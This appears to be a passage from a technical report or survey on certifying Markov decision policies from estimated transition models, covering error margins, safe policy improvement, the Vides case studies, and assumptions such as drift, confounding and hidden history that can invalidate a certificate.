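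An analyst can also choose a policy with the later test in mind. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* looks for policies that trade off predicted performance against the expected strength of the evidence when a held-out test compares them with current practice. A policy with slightly lower predicted performance but a good chance of passing can be more useful to an operator than one with high predicted performance whose test will probably be inconclusive.

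### Optimising under tightened limits

Besides acceptability, operators usually want to maximise some measure of performance $J(\pi)$, such as expected output. The nominal problem is to maximise $\hat J(\pi)$ subject to the floor and the ceiling under the estimated model. To choose among certified policies, the analyst instead maximises $\hat J(\pi)$ subject to the slack condition $\rho(\pi) \ge 0$, which tightens both limits by their margins. These margins must hold for every policy in the search. If they depend on the policy, the tightened problem also discourages policies that visit states with few records, because visiting those states widens the margins.

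Suppose the operator assigns each machine at random to either a fast routine, with an output of 100 units and a failure probability of 0.20, or a careful one, with an output of 70 and a failure probability of 0.08. With a share $x$ on the fast routine, the failure probability is $0.08+0.12x$ and the output is $70+30x$. The nominal optimum is $x=0.583$, which gives an output of 87.5 and a failure probability of exactly 0.15, the ceiling. If the failure probability were any lower, the operator could raise output by moving more machines to the fast routine. Whenever the ceiling limits performance in this way, the nominal optimum has a failure probability equal to the ceiling, so any positive margin leaves it unresolved. A margin of 0.03 lowers the effective ceiling to 0.12, which reduces the best share to one third and the output to 80.

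When the policies form a finite list, the one that looks best under the estimated model may lie slightly inside the limit, but the effect is similar. In a supplier example by Vides, the policy with the best estimated service has an upper bound of 0.2203 on its cost probability, just above the ceiling of 0.22, so he selects a neighbouring allocation.

### How much performance the tightening costs

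The loss depends on how much room the limits leave. Let ζ be the largest amount by which any policy clears the true ceiling, so the safest policy $\pi_s$ has $C(\pi_s)=b-\zeta$. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy that meets the ceiling. Before the first step, toss a biased coin, then follow $\pi_s$ throughout with probability λ and $\pi^*$ otherwise. The risk of this mixture is at most

$$(1-\lambda)b+\lambda(b-\zeta)=b-\lambda\zeta.$$

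If the ceiling is lowered by Δ, the choice $\lambda=\Delta/\zeta$ meets it. The mixture's performance is the same weighted average of the two performances, and the best policy under the lower ceiling does at least as well, so

$$\text{loss}\le\frac{\Delta}{\zeta}\,\big(J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_s)\big).$$

In the example, ζ is 0.07 and Δ is 0.03, and the formula gives $\tfrac{0.03}{0.07}\times17.5=7.5$, which is exactly the drop from 87.5 to 80.

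That calculation treats the risks as known. When the analyst optimises under the estimated model, the bound doubles. Suppose every policy's risk has a margin $m$ and its performance has a margin $m_J$. A policy with true risk $b-m$ may look as risky as $b$, and would then fail the tightened test. A mixture with $\lambda=2m/\zeta$ has a true risk of at most $b-2m$ and an estimated risk of at most $b-m$, so it is sure to pass. The selected policy $\hat\pi$ looks at least as good as this mixture, and each of the two estimates of performance can be off by $m_J$. Hence

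$$J(\hat\pi)\ge J(\pi^*)-\frac{2m}{\zeta}\big(J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_s)\big)-2m_J.$$

This requires $2m\le\zeta$. If the safest policy is only 0.01 below the ceiling and the margin is 0.03, it may be impossible to certify any policy. If there is also a floor, the argument still works when ζ is the smaller of the amounts by which a single policy clears the two limits and $m$ is the larger margin. The argument also relies on mixing policies. If the operator can only choose from a fixed list, the loss can jump to that of the next policy on the list.

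### What zero violation costs in data

Researchers in reinforcement learning study the same problem as a constrained Markov decision process, where they aim to maximise expected total reward while keeping expected total cost within a limit. They call ζ the Slater constant. An upper limit on the probability of failure fits this form if the only cost is 1, incurred on first entering the Failed state.

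Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two goals. Relaxed feasibility lets the learned policy exceed the limit slightly, by no more than the permitted loss of reward ω. Strict feasibility allows no excess. They assume a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action, and discount future rewards by γ. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples is

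$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\omega^2}\ \text{(relaxed)},\qquad \frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^5\omega^2\zeta^2}\ \text{(strict)}.$$

The relaxed figure is the same as for a problem without any limit. The strict figure has a proven matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid the dependence on ζ in the hardest cases.

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, remove the simulator. Their algorithm learns by acting in episodes of $H$ steps, as a crew would learn by running machines. It repeatedly puts a price on cost, finds the best policy at that price under the current model, and raises the price if the estimated cost is over the limit. For strict feasibility it works with a limit lowered by Δ. The numbers of episodes, again up to constants and logarithms, are

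$$\frac{|S||A|H^3}{\omega^2}\ \text{(relaxed)},\qquad \frac{|S||A|H^5}{\omega^2\zeta^2}\ \text{(strict)}.$$

The mixture argument explains the difference. Total reward is at most $H$, so tightening the constraint by Δ loses at most $(\Delta/\zeta)H$. To keep this loss below $\omega/2$, Liu and colleagues set $\Delta=\zeta\omega/(2H)$. The learned costs must then be accurate to within about Δ instead of ω. Data requirements grow with the inverse square of the error, so the number of episodes rises by a factor of order $H^2/\zeta^2$, which is about 5,100 for five steps and ζ = 0.07. This factor overstates the difficulty for a single event, whose total cost can't exceed 1, but the data requirement still grows quickly as the allowance narrows.

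The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, known rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step, and a single limit on expected cost. The algorithm also takes ζ as an input, and the paper describes its approach as building on the assumption that a safe policy and its true cost are known. In the simulator setting, Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate ζ to within a factor of 2 with additional samples. For several limits, *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) gives a relaxed bound that grows in proportion to the number of limits.

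"Zero violation" here means only that the policy returned at the end meets the cost limit with probability at least 1 − δ. During learning, the algorithm underestimates costs by design, and the policies it runs can break the limit. The returned policy is a random mixture of all those policies, and the limit applies to their average cost, so some of them may still exceed it. An operator can't read a sample size off the formulas because they omit constants, and the exploration bonuses alone contain factors of about 51 and 60. These results help in planning how much data to collect, but to certify a particular policy, the analyst still has to compute its margins from the data.

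### Near-optimal among a finite list

The loss formula needs ζ and the performance of $\pi^*$, which the analyst doesn't know. For a finite list, Vides gives a certificate that uses only computed quantities. Suppose each policy has an interval $[L(\pi),U(\pi)]$ for its true performance, and that these intervals and the margins for the limits all hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Remove the policies that are certified unacceptable, keep all the others, and let $U^*$ be the highest upper end among them. Then any certified acceptable policy with

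$$U^*-L(\pi)\le\omega$$

is within ω of the best truly acceptable policy on the list.

When the bounds hold, the test never rejects a truly acceptable policy, so the best acceptable policy is still on the list and its performance is at most $U^*$. The certified policy's performance is at least $L(\pi)$, so the best acceptable policy outperforms it by at most $U^*-L(\pi)$.

Unresolved policies have to stay in the comparison, even though the operator can't use them yet. Consider four policies:

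| Policy | Status | Performance interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | Certified acceptable | 0.80 to 0.84 |
| B | Certified acceptable | 0.76 to 0.80 |
| C | Unresolved | 0.86 to 0.92 |
| D | Certified unacceptable | 0.95 to 0.97 |

The analyst can guarantee only that A is within 0.12 of the best acceptable policy, because C may be acceptable and its performance may be 0.92. The analyst can leave out D because it breaks a limit, but leaving out C as well would make A seem to be within 0.04 of the best. More data on C's risk would improve the guarantee whether or not C proves acceptable. If it doesn't, A is within 0.04 of the best, and if it does, the operator can switch to C and be within 0.06.

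The finite-list certificate is hard to obtain. In the supplier example, with a ceiling of 0.22, the fitted model puts 25 certified policies within 0.015 of the best certified policy, but only one has the finite-list certificate. Even for a policy with no rivals, the guarantee can't be tighter than the width of that policy's own interval.

Brunskill (2010), in *When Policies Can Be Trusted*, uses a similar comparison to decide when a learning program can stop training. The program stops when, in every state, the lower bound for the best action exceeds the upper bounds for all the others. The error limits cover every state-action pair at every moment, so the program may check after each new observation. The amount of data needed depends on the gap between the best and second-best actions. For a chain of nine states with a gap of 0.39, about 5 million observations of each pair are enough, compared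 with 2 billion if the designer had fixed a tolerance of 0.01 in advance. Those figures are for δ = 0.5, which means the guarantee can fail with probability up to 0.5.

### Better than the current policy

Comparing one policy's lower bound with another's upper bound assumes the model errs in opposite directions for the two. It often can't, because both policies run in the same environment. This matters most when the operator wants to know whether a new policy is at least as good as the current one.

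Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow, in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, call a policy safe if its true return is no lower than that of the baseline, the policy in current use. Write $V(\pi,P)$ for the expected discounted return of π under the matrices $P$, and $\mathcal P$ for the set of matrices that the error bounds allow. The usual test accepts π if

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal P}V(\pi,P)\ \ge\ \max_{P\in\mathcal P}V(\pi_B,P),$$

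where $\pi_B$ is the baseline. Their criterion compares the two under the same matrices and maximises the smallest difference:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\big(V(\pi,P)-V(\pi_B,P)\big).$$

The result is never negative, since the baseline scores zero. Under the usual test, the baseline can fail even when compared with itself if the model is uncertain enough.

In one of their examples, the new policy earns 1 more than the baseline in a well-understood first state. Both policies then enter the same uncertain state, which yields either +10 or −10. The new policy's return is therefore 11 or −9, and the baseline's is 10 or −10. Evaluating each policy separately means comparing the new policy's lowest return, −9, with the baseline's highest, 10. The new policy is then rejected, although it is better by 1 whichever value is the true one.

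The same pattern holds for the machine. Suppose a new repair method changes the Worn column to (0.60, 0.37, 0.03) and doesn't change how Good machines are treated. The estimated five-step failure probability falls from 0.1084 to 0.0999. With 2,500 observations per column, setting the Good column to its worst case raises these figures to 0.1445 and 0.1356. Each rises by about 0.036, but the new method's advantage changes only from 0.0085 to 0.0088. The remaining question is how well the records determine the two repair columns.

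The joint comparison is harder to compute. The worst case must use the same matrix for both chains, so the backward recursion no longer works separately in each state. Petrik and colleagues prove that finding the smallest difference is NP-hard even for a fixed policy. The best policy may also have to randomise. In another of their examples, one action beats the baseline by 1 in the first possible world and ties in the second, while another action does the reverse. Neither action guarantees any improvement, but choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an expected improvement of 0.5.

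The problem becomes tractable if the baseline's transitions are known exactly. The approximate algorithm therefore sets the error of those columns to zero, on the grounds that the baseline usually generated most of the data. This is reasonable for finding a candidate policy but not enough for certifying one, because the columns do have some error.

They tested the algorithm on two simulated problems. The first was a grid that represents customers' dealings with a website, with results averaged over 40 runs. With few samples, the policy that was optimal under the estimated model could be much worse than the baseline. The approximate algorithm was reliably safe and clearly outperformed the other methods, because it departed from the baseline only where the model was accurate. The second problem was trading energy with a battery. The battery's physics was known, so the only uncertain transitions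 were those between ten price states, rather than those for 1,000 state-action pairs. The algorithm did best in most cases, but these results average only five runs. A robust method that ignored the baseline did about as well as optimizing for the estimated model.

In their earlier paper, Chow and colleagues return the baseline whenever no other policy passes, so an operator who asks only for an improvement always has a policy to run. An operator who sets absolute limits has no such fallback, because the current policy may break them, and a policy that improves on it may still exceed them.

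Measuring the baseline directly can connect the two kinds of guarantee. If a trial of the current routine bounds its failure probability at 0.149, and a joint comparison shows that a new routine is no riskier, then the new routine also meets the ceiling of 0.15. This conclusion relies on both bounds, so the probability that either bound fails is at most the sum of their coverage failure probabilities.

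## What three synthetic case studies show

Vides applies the three-way test to three decisions: how a person divides effort between training and recovery, how a firm divides its orders among suppliers, and how a firm divides its efforts to keep customers. For each, he simulates records from a model with known matrices, called the generator, then fits a second model to those records and tests policies on the fitted model. The margins in his final results also come from the generator, which an analyst working with field data would not have. The studies therefore show how certification sorts policies when valid margins are available, but they give no guarantee obtainable from field data.

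### Margins taken from the generator

Vides can compute each policy's true probabilities as well as the estimated ones. For a declared list Π of policies, he sets each margin to the largest gap between the two:

$$m_R=\max_{\pi\in\Pi}|\hat R(\pi)-R(\pi)|,\qquad m_C=\max_{\pi\in\Pi}|\hat C(\pi)-C(\pi)|.$$

Vides calls these margins oracle diagnostics. Anyone who can compute them already knows which policies are acceptable and so learns nothing from the certificate. He classifies each policy using only its estimate and the common margin, as a field analyst would. No smaller common margin would be valid for the whole list, so with the same fitted model, a valid common margin computed from data could certify no more policies than he reports.

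He first checked the fitting method on a separate model with four states, three resources and two regimes. For each regime he simulated 240 pairs of a state distribution and an allocation, with outcome counts from 2,000 cases per pair. The fitted model's average errors on held-out data were between 0.0021 and 0.0038. Over twelve steps, the same constant allocation was best under both the fitted and the true model, and the probability of the good outcome was 0.3566 under the fitted model and 0.3570 under the true one. The matching allocation is weak evidence of a good fit, because the probability changes linearly with the allocation and the best choice therefore lies at one of the permitted region's few corners. Every permitted allocation also gave a probability within 0.02 of the best.

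### Personal preparation

In the first study, a person is in one of four states (low, developing, ready or fatigued) and divides resources among recovery, sustainable training and demanding training. The regime is either ordinary or an assessment period. For each regime, Vides simulated 2,500 cases for each of 260 pairs, a total of 650,000 cases.

The good event is high success at the end of the horizon, and its probability must be at least 0.25. The bad event is an unsustainable burden, and its probability must not exceed 0.18 at any step. Sustainable training must take between 25% and 55% of the resources, and demanding training at most 25%. Vides tested the 195 constant allocations within these limits on a grid with steps of two percentage points.

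The margins are 0.00124 for success and 0.00112 for burden. Under the fitted model, 44 allocations are nominally acceptable. The test certifies 39, leaves 10 unresolved and rejects 146. Five of the unresolved ones are nominally acceptable. The other five miss a limit under the fitted model, but by too little for the test to reject them.

The selected allocation gives 28% to recovery, 54% to sustainable training and 18% to demanding training. Its estimates are 0.27783 for success and 0.17703 for burden, so

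$$0.27783-0.00124=0.27659\ge 0.25,\qquad 0.17703+0.00112=0.17815\le 0.18.$$

It clears the tightened floor by 0.02659 and the tightened ceiling by only 0.00185, so its slack is 0.00185.

Vides also tested a feedback rule that sets the allocation from the current state distribution. He fitted it to noise-free data and recovered it almost exactly. Its estimates are 0.25764 for success and 0.16384 for burden, and its slack is 0.00676, this time limited by the floor. Compared with the constant allocation, the rule lowers success by about two percentage points and burden by 1.3 points. An operator who required a reserve of 0.005 could accept the feedback rule but not the constant allocation.

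### Supplier allocation

In the second study, a firm's stock is healthy, normal, low or delayed, and demand is ordinary or stressed. The firm divides its orders among a flexible supplier, a reliable supplier and a third option that combines expedited orders with buffer stock. The amount of simulated data is the same as before. The probability of high service at the end must be at least 0.48. Vides compares two ceilings on the largest per-step probability of an unsustainable cost, 0.22 for a cautious firm and 0.24 for one that puts continuity of supply first. The business context determines the ceiling before any policies are compared.

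The list contains 616 constant allocations, which matches a grid with steps of one percentage point. The margins are 0.00310 for service and 0.00133 for cost.

| | Ceiling 0.22 | Ceiling 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Nominally acceptable | 50 | 303 |
| Certified acceptable | 28 | 275 |
| Unresolved | 53 | 57 |
| Certified unacceptable | 535 | 284 |
| Selected shares: flexible, reliable, expedite/buffer | 15%, 30%, 55% | 0%, 28%, 72% |
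| Estimated service of the selected policy | 0.49897 | 0.55129 |
| Upper bound on its cost probability | 0.21910 | 0.23965 |
| Slack | 0.00090 | 0.00035 |

Raising the risk ceiling by two percentage points multiplies the number of certified allocations by almost ten. The same margins also leave a smaller share of the nominally acceptable allocations unresolved, 28 of 303 compared with 22 of 50 under the stricter ceiling. The share is larger under the stricter ceiling because, when few allocations are acceptable, a larger proportion of them lies close to a limit.

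Under the stricter ceiling of 0.22, the allocation with the best estimated service gives 14% to the flexible supplier, 30% to the reliable one and 56% to the expedite/buffer option. Its estimated cost probability is about 0.2190, but adding the margin gives an upper bound of 0.2203, so the allocation is unresolved. Moving one percentage point from the expedite/buffer option to the flexible supplier lowers the upper bound to 0.2191, and Vides selects that allocation instead.

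He then tested two feedback rules against the stricter ceiling. The first represents a purchasing team's rule for escalating orders when stock runs low. Vides did not fit this rule to data, but the test applies to it as to any other policy. The rule's estimated service probability is 0.42721 and the margin for the pair of rules is 0.0025, so the true value is at most 0.42970. This is below the floor of 0.48, so the test rejects the rule even though its cost is well under the ceiling. The revised rule shifts more of the escalation to the reliable supplier and the expedite/buffer option. Its service probability is at least 0.49748 and its cost is at most 0.21400, so it passes with a slack of 0.00600. The true service probability is 0.50172 and the true cost is 0.21229, both within the bounds.

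The limits stayed fixed while the rule changed, and Vides's margins cover both rules because he computed them over the pair.

### Customer retention

The first two studies fit the feedback rule from exact data or take it as given. In the third, the records of the rule are noisy too. Customers are stable, vulnerable, at risk or disengaged, and a firm divides a limited capacity among routine service, personal contact and incentives to stay. The commercial regime is ordinary or adverse. The firm's rule sets the average allocation from the mix of customers, but the records show only how $N$ individual interventions were actually divided. For each regime, Vides simulated 160 pairs of a customer mix and an allocation, fitted the rule and the outcome model, and tested the fitted rule. To pass, the rule had to give a probability of at least 0.183 of a favourable return at the end and keep the probability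 of excessive cost at or below 0.112 at every step. He repeated this 30 times for each value of $N$.

| Observations per allocation | Median L1 error of the fitted rule | Median gap in return | Median gap in cost | Certified | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0161 | 0.00285 | 0.00142 | 17 | 13 |
| 500 | 0.0071 | 0.00128 | 0.00084 | 18 | 12 |
| 2,500 | 0.0034 | 0.00053 | 0.00043 | 27 | 3 |

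The gaps are the generator-based margins. Five times as much data cuts the rule's error by slightly more than half, in line with the square-root law. With 30 repetitions, the increase from 17 to 18 certified policies could easily be due to chance, but the rise to 27 is clearer. The test rejected none of the fitted policies.

More data improved predictions much less for actions that the firm had not taken. When Vides paired customer mixes with independently chosen allocations, the average L1 error of the predicted returns and costs was about 0.04 to 0.07. The allocation in the firm's records always follows from the customer mix, so the records hardly show what a different allocation would do for the same customers. An L1 error of 0.05 can shift the probability of an event by 0.025, about fifty times the median gaps for the fitted rule at 2,500 observations. The 27 certificates therefore apply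 only to the fitted rules, and the firm couldn't use the same model to certify a very different way of treating its customers.

### Margins from the full matrix errors

In the first two studies, margins computed from the errors of the entire fitted matrices left every policy Vides selected unresolved, although the average L1 prediction errors on held-out data were only 0.0027 to 0.0060. Vides computed the matrix errors by comparing the fitted matrices with the generator, so an analyst who had to bound them from data would get even larger margins.

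One reason is that the selected policies are close to their ceilings. The room in the table is the ceiling minus the estimated probability of the bad event, so it is the largest margin that would still certify the policy.

| Selected policy | Room below the ceiling | Generator-based margin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal preparation | 0.00297 | 0.00112 | 2.7 |
| Suppliers, ceiling 0.22 | 0.00222 | 0.00133 | 1.7 |
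| Suppliers, ceiling 0.24 | 0.00168 | 0.00133 | 1.3 |

A margin is half of an L1 error, so the cautious supplier policy needs a bound of at most 0.0044 on the L1 error of its predicted costs. A bound built from the worst column is at least as large as every prediction error it covers, and some average prediction errors already reached 0.0060.

The larger problem is that different matrices can give identical predictions, because the data can't separate the two parts of Vides's models. In his calibration, the cost model weights the present state by 0.80 and the allocation by 0.20. Adding a vector of L1 length 0.02 to every column of the state part and subtracting four times that vector from every column of the allocation part changes no prediction. A worst-case bound doesn't account for this cancellation. Although the error has no effect on the outcome, the bound adds $0.8\times0.02$ and $0.2\times0.08$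 to get an L1 error of 0.032, and so a margin of 0.016, which is more than five times the room of any policy in the table.

A change that improves prediction can even make the matrix harder to determine. In his August paper on stochastic liftings, Vides bounds the matrix error by the fitting error plus the noise, divided by the smallest singular value of the data matrix. That value is small when the recorded situations hardly vary in some direction. In one simulated chaotic system, adding past observations to the model lowered the average prediction error from 0.0159 to about 0.0113, but it also lowered the smallest nonzero singular value from 0.147 to 0.0028. For the same fitting error and noise, the bound on the matrix error is then about fifty times as large.

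Generator-based margins avoid these problems because they compare the two models' final probabilities for each policy, after all cancellations.

### What a field study would have to replace

A field analyst needs a bound on the same final probabilities, computed from data. The most direct way is to try the selected policy on new cases. Suppose each trial reproduces the estimated probability of the bad event, and the analyst wants a one-sided 95% upper limit at or below the ceiling. A separate limit for each step is enough, because the largest of these limits can be too low only if the limit for the truly worst step is too low. The exact Clopper–Pearson limit needs far fewer cases than Hoeffding's inequality:

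| Selected policy | New cases, Hoeffding | New cases, Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| Personal preparation | 170,000 | 45,000 |
| Suppliers, ceiling 0.22 | 304,000 | 95,000 |
| Suppliers, ceiling 0.24 | 531,000 | 175,000 |

These trials are larger than most firms could run, and they would show only whether the policy stays under the ceiling. Choosing a policy with a wider margin below the ceiling would take far fewer cases, since doubling the margin cuts the number needed to about a quarter.

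*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) compared such direct trials with interval models in a simulated grid world where the chance of slipping varied between tasks. For the same number of runs, the direct bounds were consistently tighter. The interval model did worse on a larger grid because its allowance for error was divided among more transitions. The paper also shows why 45,000 cases from one place may not be enough. Runs within one task share its conditions, so a guarantee for new tasks requires a sample of tasks as well as many runs in each. Similarly, a firm that tries a retention policy on all its customers in one good year has tested it only under that year's conditions.

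Past records can sometimes replace a trial. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) summarises an earlier method that uses historical data to put a lower confidence bound on a new policy's expected performance before a business deploys it. One version tightens the bound by assuming that the average is normally distributed, which the paper calls a "false but reasonable assumption", so its confidence level isn't guaranteed. These methods reweight past outcomes by how likely the new policy was to take the same actions. They can't evaluate actions missing from the records, which is where the retention model was also weakest. *PERRY* (2025) proposes two ways to compute confidence intervals from real and synthetic data together. A simulator can then contribute to the estimate alongside real data, whereas in Vides's studies the generator alone supplies the margin.

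The analyst would also have to account for errors that the simulations leave out. In all three studies, Vides observes the state distribution and the regime without error, and the true process has the same form as the fitted model. He writes that an application would need to compute simultaneous bounds from data, validate the regime labels, and model how the state is observed.

Finally, an analyst can't keep adding data until a policy passes and still rely on ordinary intervals. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) found that most published methods for verifying decision processes from repeated sampling have this flaw. They recompute their intervals after each batch with the full allowance for error, and stop once the result is precise enough. The paper shows that if an ordinary interval's width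 shrinks with the square root of the sample size, an analyst who keeps sampling is certain to reach a point where the interval excludes the true value. Confidence sequences are valid at all sample sizes at once. Unlike a separate error allowance for each batch, they also take advantage of the overlap between successive data sets. With these sequences and more selective sampling, the paper's software needed on average a fiftieth as many samples as the previous best method.

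## Assumptions that can void a certificate, and how to check them

Every margin so far assumes that a single true matrix $P$ exists, that the records are draws from its columns, and that the same matrix will apply when the operator runs the policy. If any of these assumptions is false, a correct calculation can still certify a policy that breaks its limits.

Let $\bar p$ be the column that the estimate $\hat p$ approaches as records accumulate, and $p$ the column that will apply in use. Then

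$$\|\hat p - p\|_1 \le \|\hat p - \bar p\|_1 + \|\bar p - p\|_1.$$

The first term, sampling error, shrinks as the analyst collects more records, but the second, model-form error, stays the same. Confidence bounds cover only sampling error. When model-form error is large, more data can do harm, because the interval narrows around the wrong value until it excludes the right one. A model-form error of one percentage point in the machine's failure probabilities, like that of the alternative matrix considered at the start, is enough to breach the operator's ceiling.

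Sampling error can also shrink slowly. Zhang and Soudjani (2026), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, study continuous systems divided into finitely many states. Under their assumptions, the error in the transition probabilities falls at the rate $n^{-1/(3+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $d$ is the dimension of the system. At this rate, halving the error in a three-dimensional system takes 64 times as much data. The rate is asymptotic, so it doesn't give an error margin for a particular data set.

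### History missing from the state

Suppose a machine that has just become Worn usually has a simple fault, and one that has been Worn for longer usually has a stubborn one. A newly Worn machine stays Worn for another step with probability 0.18, and one that has been Worn for longer does so with probability 0.78. Each fails with probability 0.05. In a long record, 55% of the steps that start in Worn come from newly Worn machines, so the pooled column is exactly the same as before, (0.50, 0.45, 0.05).

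The operator now wants the probability that a Worn machine stays Worn for three more steps to be at most 0.10. The estimated model gives $0.45^3 = 0.091$, so with enough data the analyst certifies the policy. But the true probability is 0.27 for a Worn machine picked at random from the record, and 0.47 for one that has already been Worn for at least two steps.

The proof pairs a real machine with a simulated one in the same state and assumes that their next moves have nearly the same distribution. This assumption fails because the real machine's next move also depends on how it reached that state. To detect this, the analyst can count the transitions out of Worn separately for each previous state, and would find 18% in one group and 78% in the other. Splitting Worn into two states removes the error but adds a column to estimate.

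Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, turn this check into a general test. If the Markov assumption holds, the past doesn't help predict the future once the present is known. They fit two predictors from the present state, one for the next state and one for the previous state, and check whether their errors are correlated. In theory, the expected correlation is zero under the Markov assumption even if one predictor is wrong. If the test rejects the assumption, they add one more past step to the state and test again.

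The test assumes that a fixed rule chose the actions from the current state and that the process behaved the same way throughout, so drift or a change in the crew's habits can cause a rejection. *Consistent Order Determination of Markov Decision Process* (2024) reports that repeated testing of this kind doesn't settle on the right amount of history even with unlimited data, and proposes an estimator that does. Failing to reject is also weak evidence when there is little data. To certify a policy, the analyst needs an upper limit on how far the history-specific columns can be from the pooled one, and adds that limit to ε.

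Worst-case evaluation can tolerate some missing history. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues let the adversary choose each column based on the full history, so their guarantee holds if the true column lies in the set for every history. But intervals computed from pooled counts shrink around the average. In this example, the interval for staying Worn would have to cover 0.18 to 0.78, and a pooled interval based on thousands of steps is too narrow for that.

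### Unreliable readings of the state

Adding history doesn't fully repair a model when the records contain only imperfect readings of the state. Shi and colleagues explain that the hidden state links readings from before and after any window, so an older reading can still carry information that the window lacks. If their test still rejects the Markov property with many past steps included, they conclude that the process is only partly observed. A simpler sign is a recorded transition that can't happen, such as a machine going from Failed to Worn when nobody replaced or repaired it.

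A small reading error in a common state can distort the data for a rarer one. The machine with replacement spends 85.3% of its time in Good and 12.4% in Worn. If inspectors mistake 2% of Good machines for Worn, about 12% of the machines they record as Worn are really Good. The estimated failure probability from Worn then approaches 0.046 instead of 0.05, and more inspections of the same kind don't correct it. Reinspecting a random sample more carefully would reveal the misreading rates.

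The analyst can then use a filter, a rule that turns the readings so far into a probability for each state. Vides requires the policy to act on the filter's output during both certification and use. If the simulated crew acts on the true state, which the real crew doesn't see, the certificate covers a policy that the real crew can't follow.

### Pooled individuals who behave differently

Suppose three quarters of a group of machines or people have a constant 0.01 chance of failure per step, and the rest have a constant 0.05 chance. The average chance at the first step is 0.02. But those with the higher chance tend to fail earlier, so they contribute fewer steps to the records. If every individual is followed until failure, the average lifetime is 80 steps, so the pooled estimate approaches 1/80 = 0.0125.

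| Group | Probability of failure within five steps |
|---|---|
| Prediction from the pooled estimate | 0.061 |
| Actual average for new individuals | 0.093 |
| Sturdy individuals | 0.049 |
| Frail individuals | 0.226 |

The inequalities assume that all draws come from one column, but here they come from two. With a limit of 0.08, the pooled model would certify a policy whose average risk exceeds the limit. With a limit of 0.15, the policy's average risk is acceptable, but a quarter of the individuals face a much higher risk.

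If individuals differ in type, the failure rate among the survivors falls with time, even though each individual's rate is constant. Individuals with several recorded events also differ from one another more than chance would explain. An individual's type is in effect a hidden state that never changes, so the test for missing history may also detect these differences.

A trial on a random sample of new individuals gives a valid bound on the average risk. To bound the risk for each group, the analyst needs separate columns for each group or a worst case over the groups. Vides makes the same distinction for personal records. Pooling records from different people requires an explicit assumption that one person's results carry over to another, and population frequencies don't automatically provide guarantees for individuals.

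### Drift

If transition probabilities change over time, the matrix that generated the records isn't the one that will apply when the policy is used. Comparing the older half of the records with the newer half may reveal such a change.

Suppose each column moves by at most $d$ in L1 distance per week, and the records are spread evenly over the last $T$ weeks. Their average age is $T/2$, so the average column of that period is at most $dT/2$ from today's. Hoeffding's inequality also covers independent draws with different probabilities, so Weissman's bound still holds around the average column. With 100 observations of each of the machine's two uncertain columns per week, the total error is at most

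$$\frac{3.31}{\sqrt{100\,T}} + \frac{dT}{2}.$$

A longer record lowers the first term and raises the second. For $d = 0.0001$, the best length is about 222 weeks, which gives a bound of 0.033. Certifying the routine with the additive bound requires a value of at most 0.0166, so no length of record is enough with this method. The analyst has to collect data faster or use a tighter bound. Past drift doesn't limit future drift, so $d$ has to come from knowledge of how the system ages.

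An introductory text also called *Robust Markov Decision Processes* describes models in which the transition probabilities may change in every period but always stay in the same set. The backward recursion allows for this. But a true probability may already lie near one end of its interval, and drift could then carry it outside, so the analyst should widen each interval by the greatest drift expected. With 2,600 observations per column, the machine's worst-case failure probability was 0.1493, and raising the upper ends of both failure entries by 0.0002 would put it above the ceiling.

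Drift also limits how long a certificate stays valid. If both failure probabilities rise by at most 0.0001 a month, the five-step failure probability rises by about 0.00045 a month. A slack of 0.01 then lasts about 22 months, counted from the average date of the records.

### Mislabelled regimes

Suppose a heavy load raises a Good machine's failure probability from 0.02 to 0.06 and lowers its chance of staying Good by the same amount, so the columns for ordinary and heavy load differ by 0.08 in total. If 10% of the steps labelled "heavy" were really ordinary, the estimated failure probability under heavy load approaches 0.056 instead of 0.06, and the heavy-load column is off by 0.008 in total. If the Worn column has the same error, the additive margin over five steps grows by 0.02.

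A wrong label in use does more damage, because the analyst then applies the wrong column for that step, which can add as much as 0.04 to the margin. Vides warns that analysts can't treat uncertainty about labels as part of the matrix error. They must account for it separately in the validation or the margins, and a policy must not depend on a regime that the operator can't observe at the time.

If the records under one label fall into two clusters with different frequencies, some of the labels may be wrong. The analyst can recheck a random sample of labels against a reliable source and compute an upper confidence limit on the share that are wrong. Without a reliable source, the safest choice is to certify the policy for every sequence of regimes that could occur. Mislabeling differs from the threshold problem described earlier, where the labels are right but the estimated and true runs switch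 at different times.

### Actions chosen for unrecorded reasons

As explained earlier, actions absent from the records have no usable error bound. Estimates for actions that appear often can also be misleading. Suppose half of all Worn machines rattle. After a quick patch, a rattling machine fails with probability 0.09 and a quiet one with probability 0.01. The crew overhauls the rattling machines and patches the quiet ones, but nobody records which machines rattle.

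In the records, patched machines fail with probability 0.01. If a new policy patches every Worn machine to save money, the true probability is 0.05, because the records cover only the machines that the crew chose to patch. Checking the counts won't expose this error, since they include thousands of patches.

The analyst has to ask how past crews chose their actions, and whether they used information that the records lack. Assigning actions at random for some machines removes this problem for those machines. If randomizing is too dangerous, the certificate should cover only policies that choose actions the same way the crews did.

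### Unlimited horizons

A very rare transition has little effect over a finite horizon. For example, a transition with probability one in a million changes any five-step probability by at most five in a million. But over an unlimited horizon, it can change a probability from 0 to 1.

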